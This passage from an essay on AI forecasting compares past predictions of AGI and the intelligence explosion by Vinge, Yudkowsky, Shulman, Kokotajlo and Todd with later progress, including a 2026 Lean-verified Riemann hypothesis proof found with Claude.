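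Some of these dates look more plausible now than they did ten years ago. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. If superhuman AI followed within a year or so, it would arrive within Vinge's range. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Expert forecasters and the public did worst, AI researchers did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. Todd had been bolder than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September.

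Recent forecasters therefore made the opposite mistake to the institute's, and Yudkowsky may have made both mistakes. By 2013 his median for the intelligence explosion was about 2035, while Carl Shulman's was about 2080. If it happens in 2029, Yudkowsky's 2002 forecast will have been at least nine years too early and his 2013 forecast about six years too late. When a reader asked how he had arrived at 2035, he wondered whether to remove both dates and say only that his and Shulman's medians were 45 years apart, presumably because neither of them trusted the exact years. Without the dates, later readers could not have scored either forecast.

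It is hard to predict when a discovery will be made, which is a good reason for forecasts to give wide ranges. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They thought its age suggested that nobody was about to prove it. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

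Leaving out early dates can hide successes as well as failures. Muehlhauser and the academic historians Burden and colleagues both discuss Vinge's 1993 paper without giving his range of dates. Their readers won't learn that Vinge was right if the singularity comes before the end of 2030, or that he was wrong if it doesn't.
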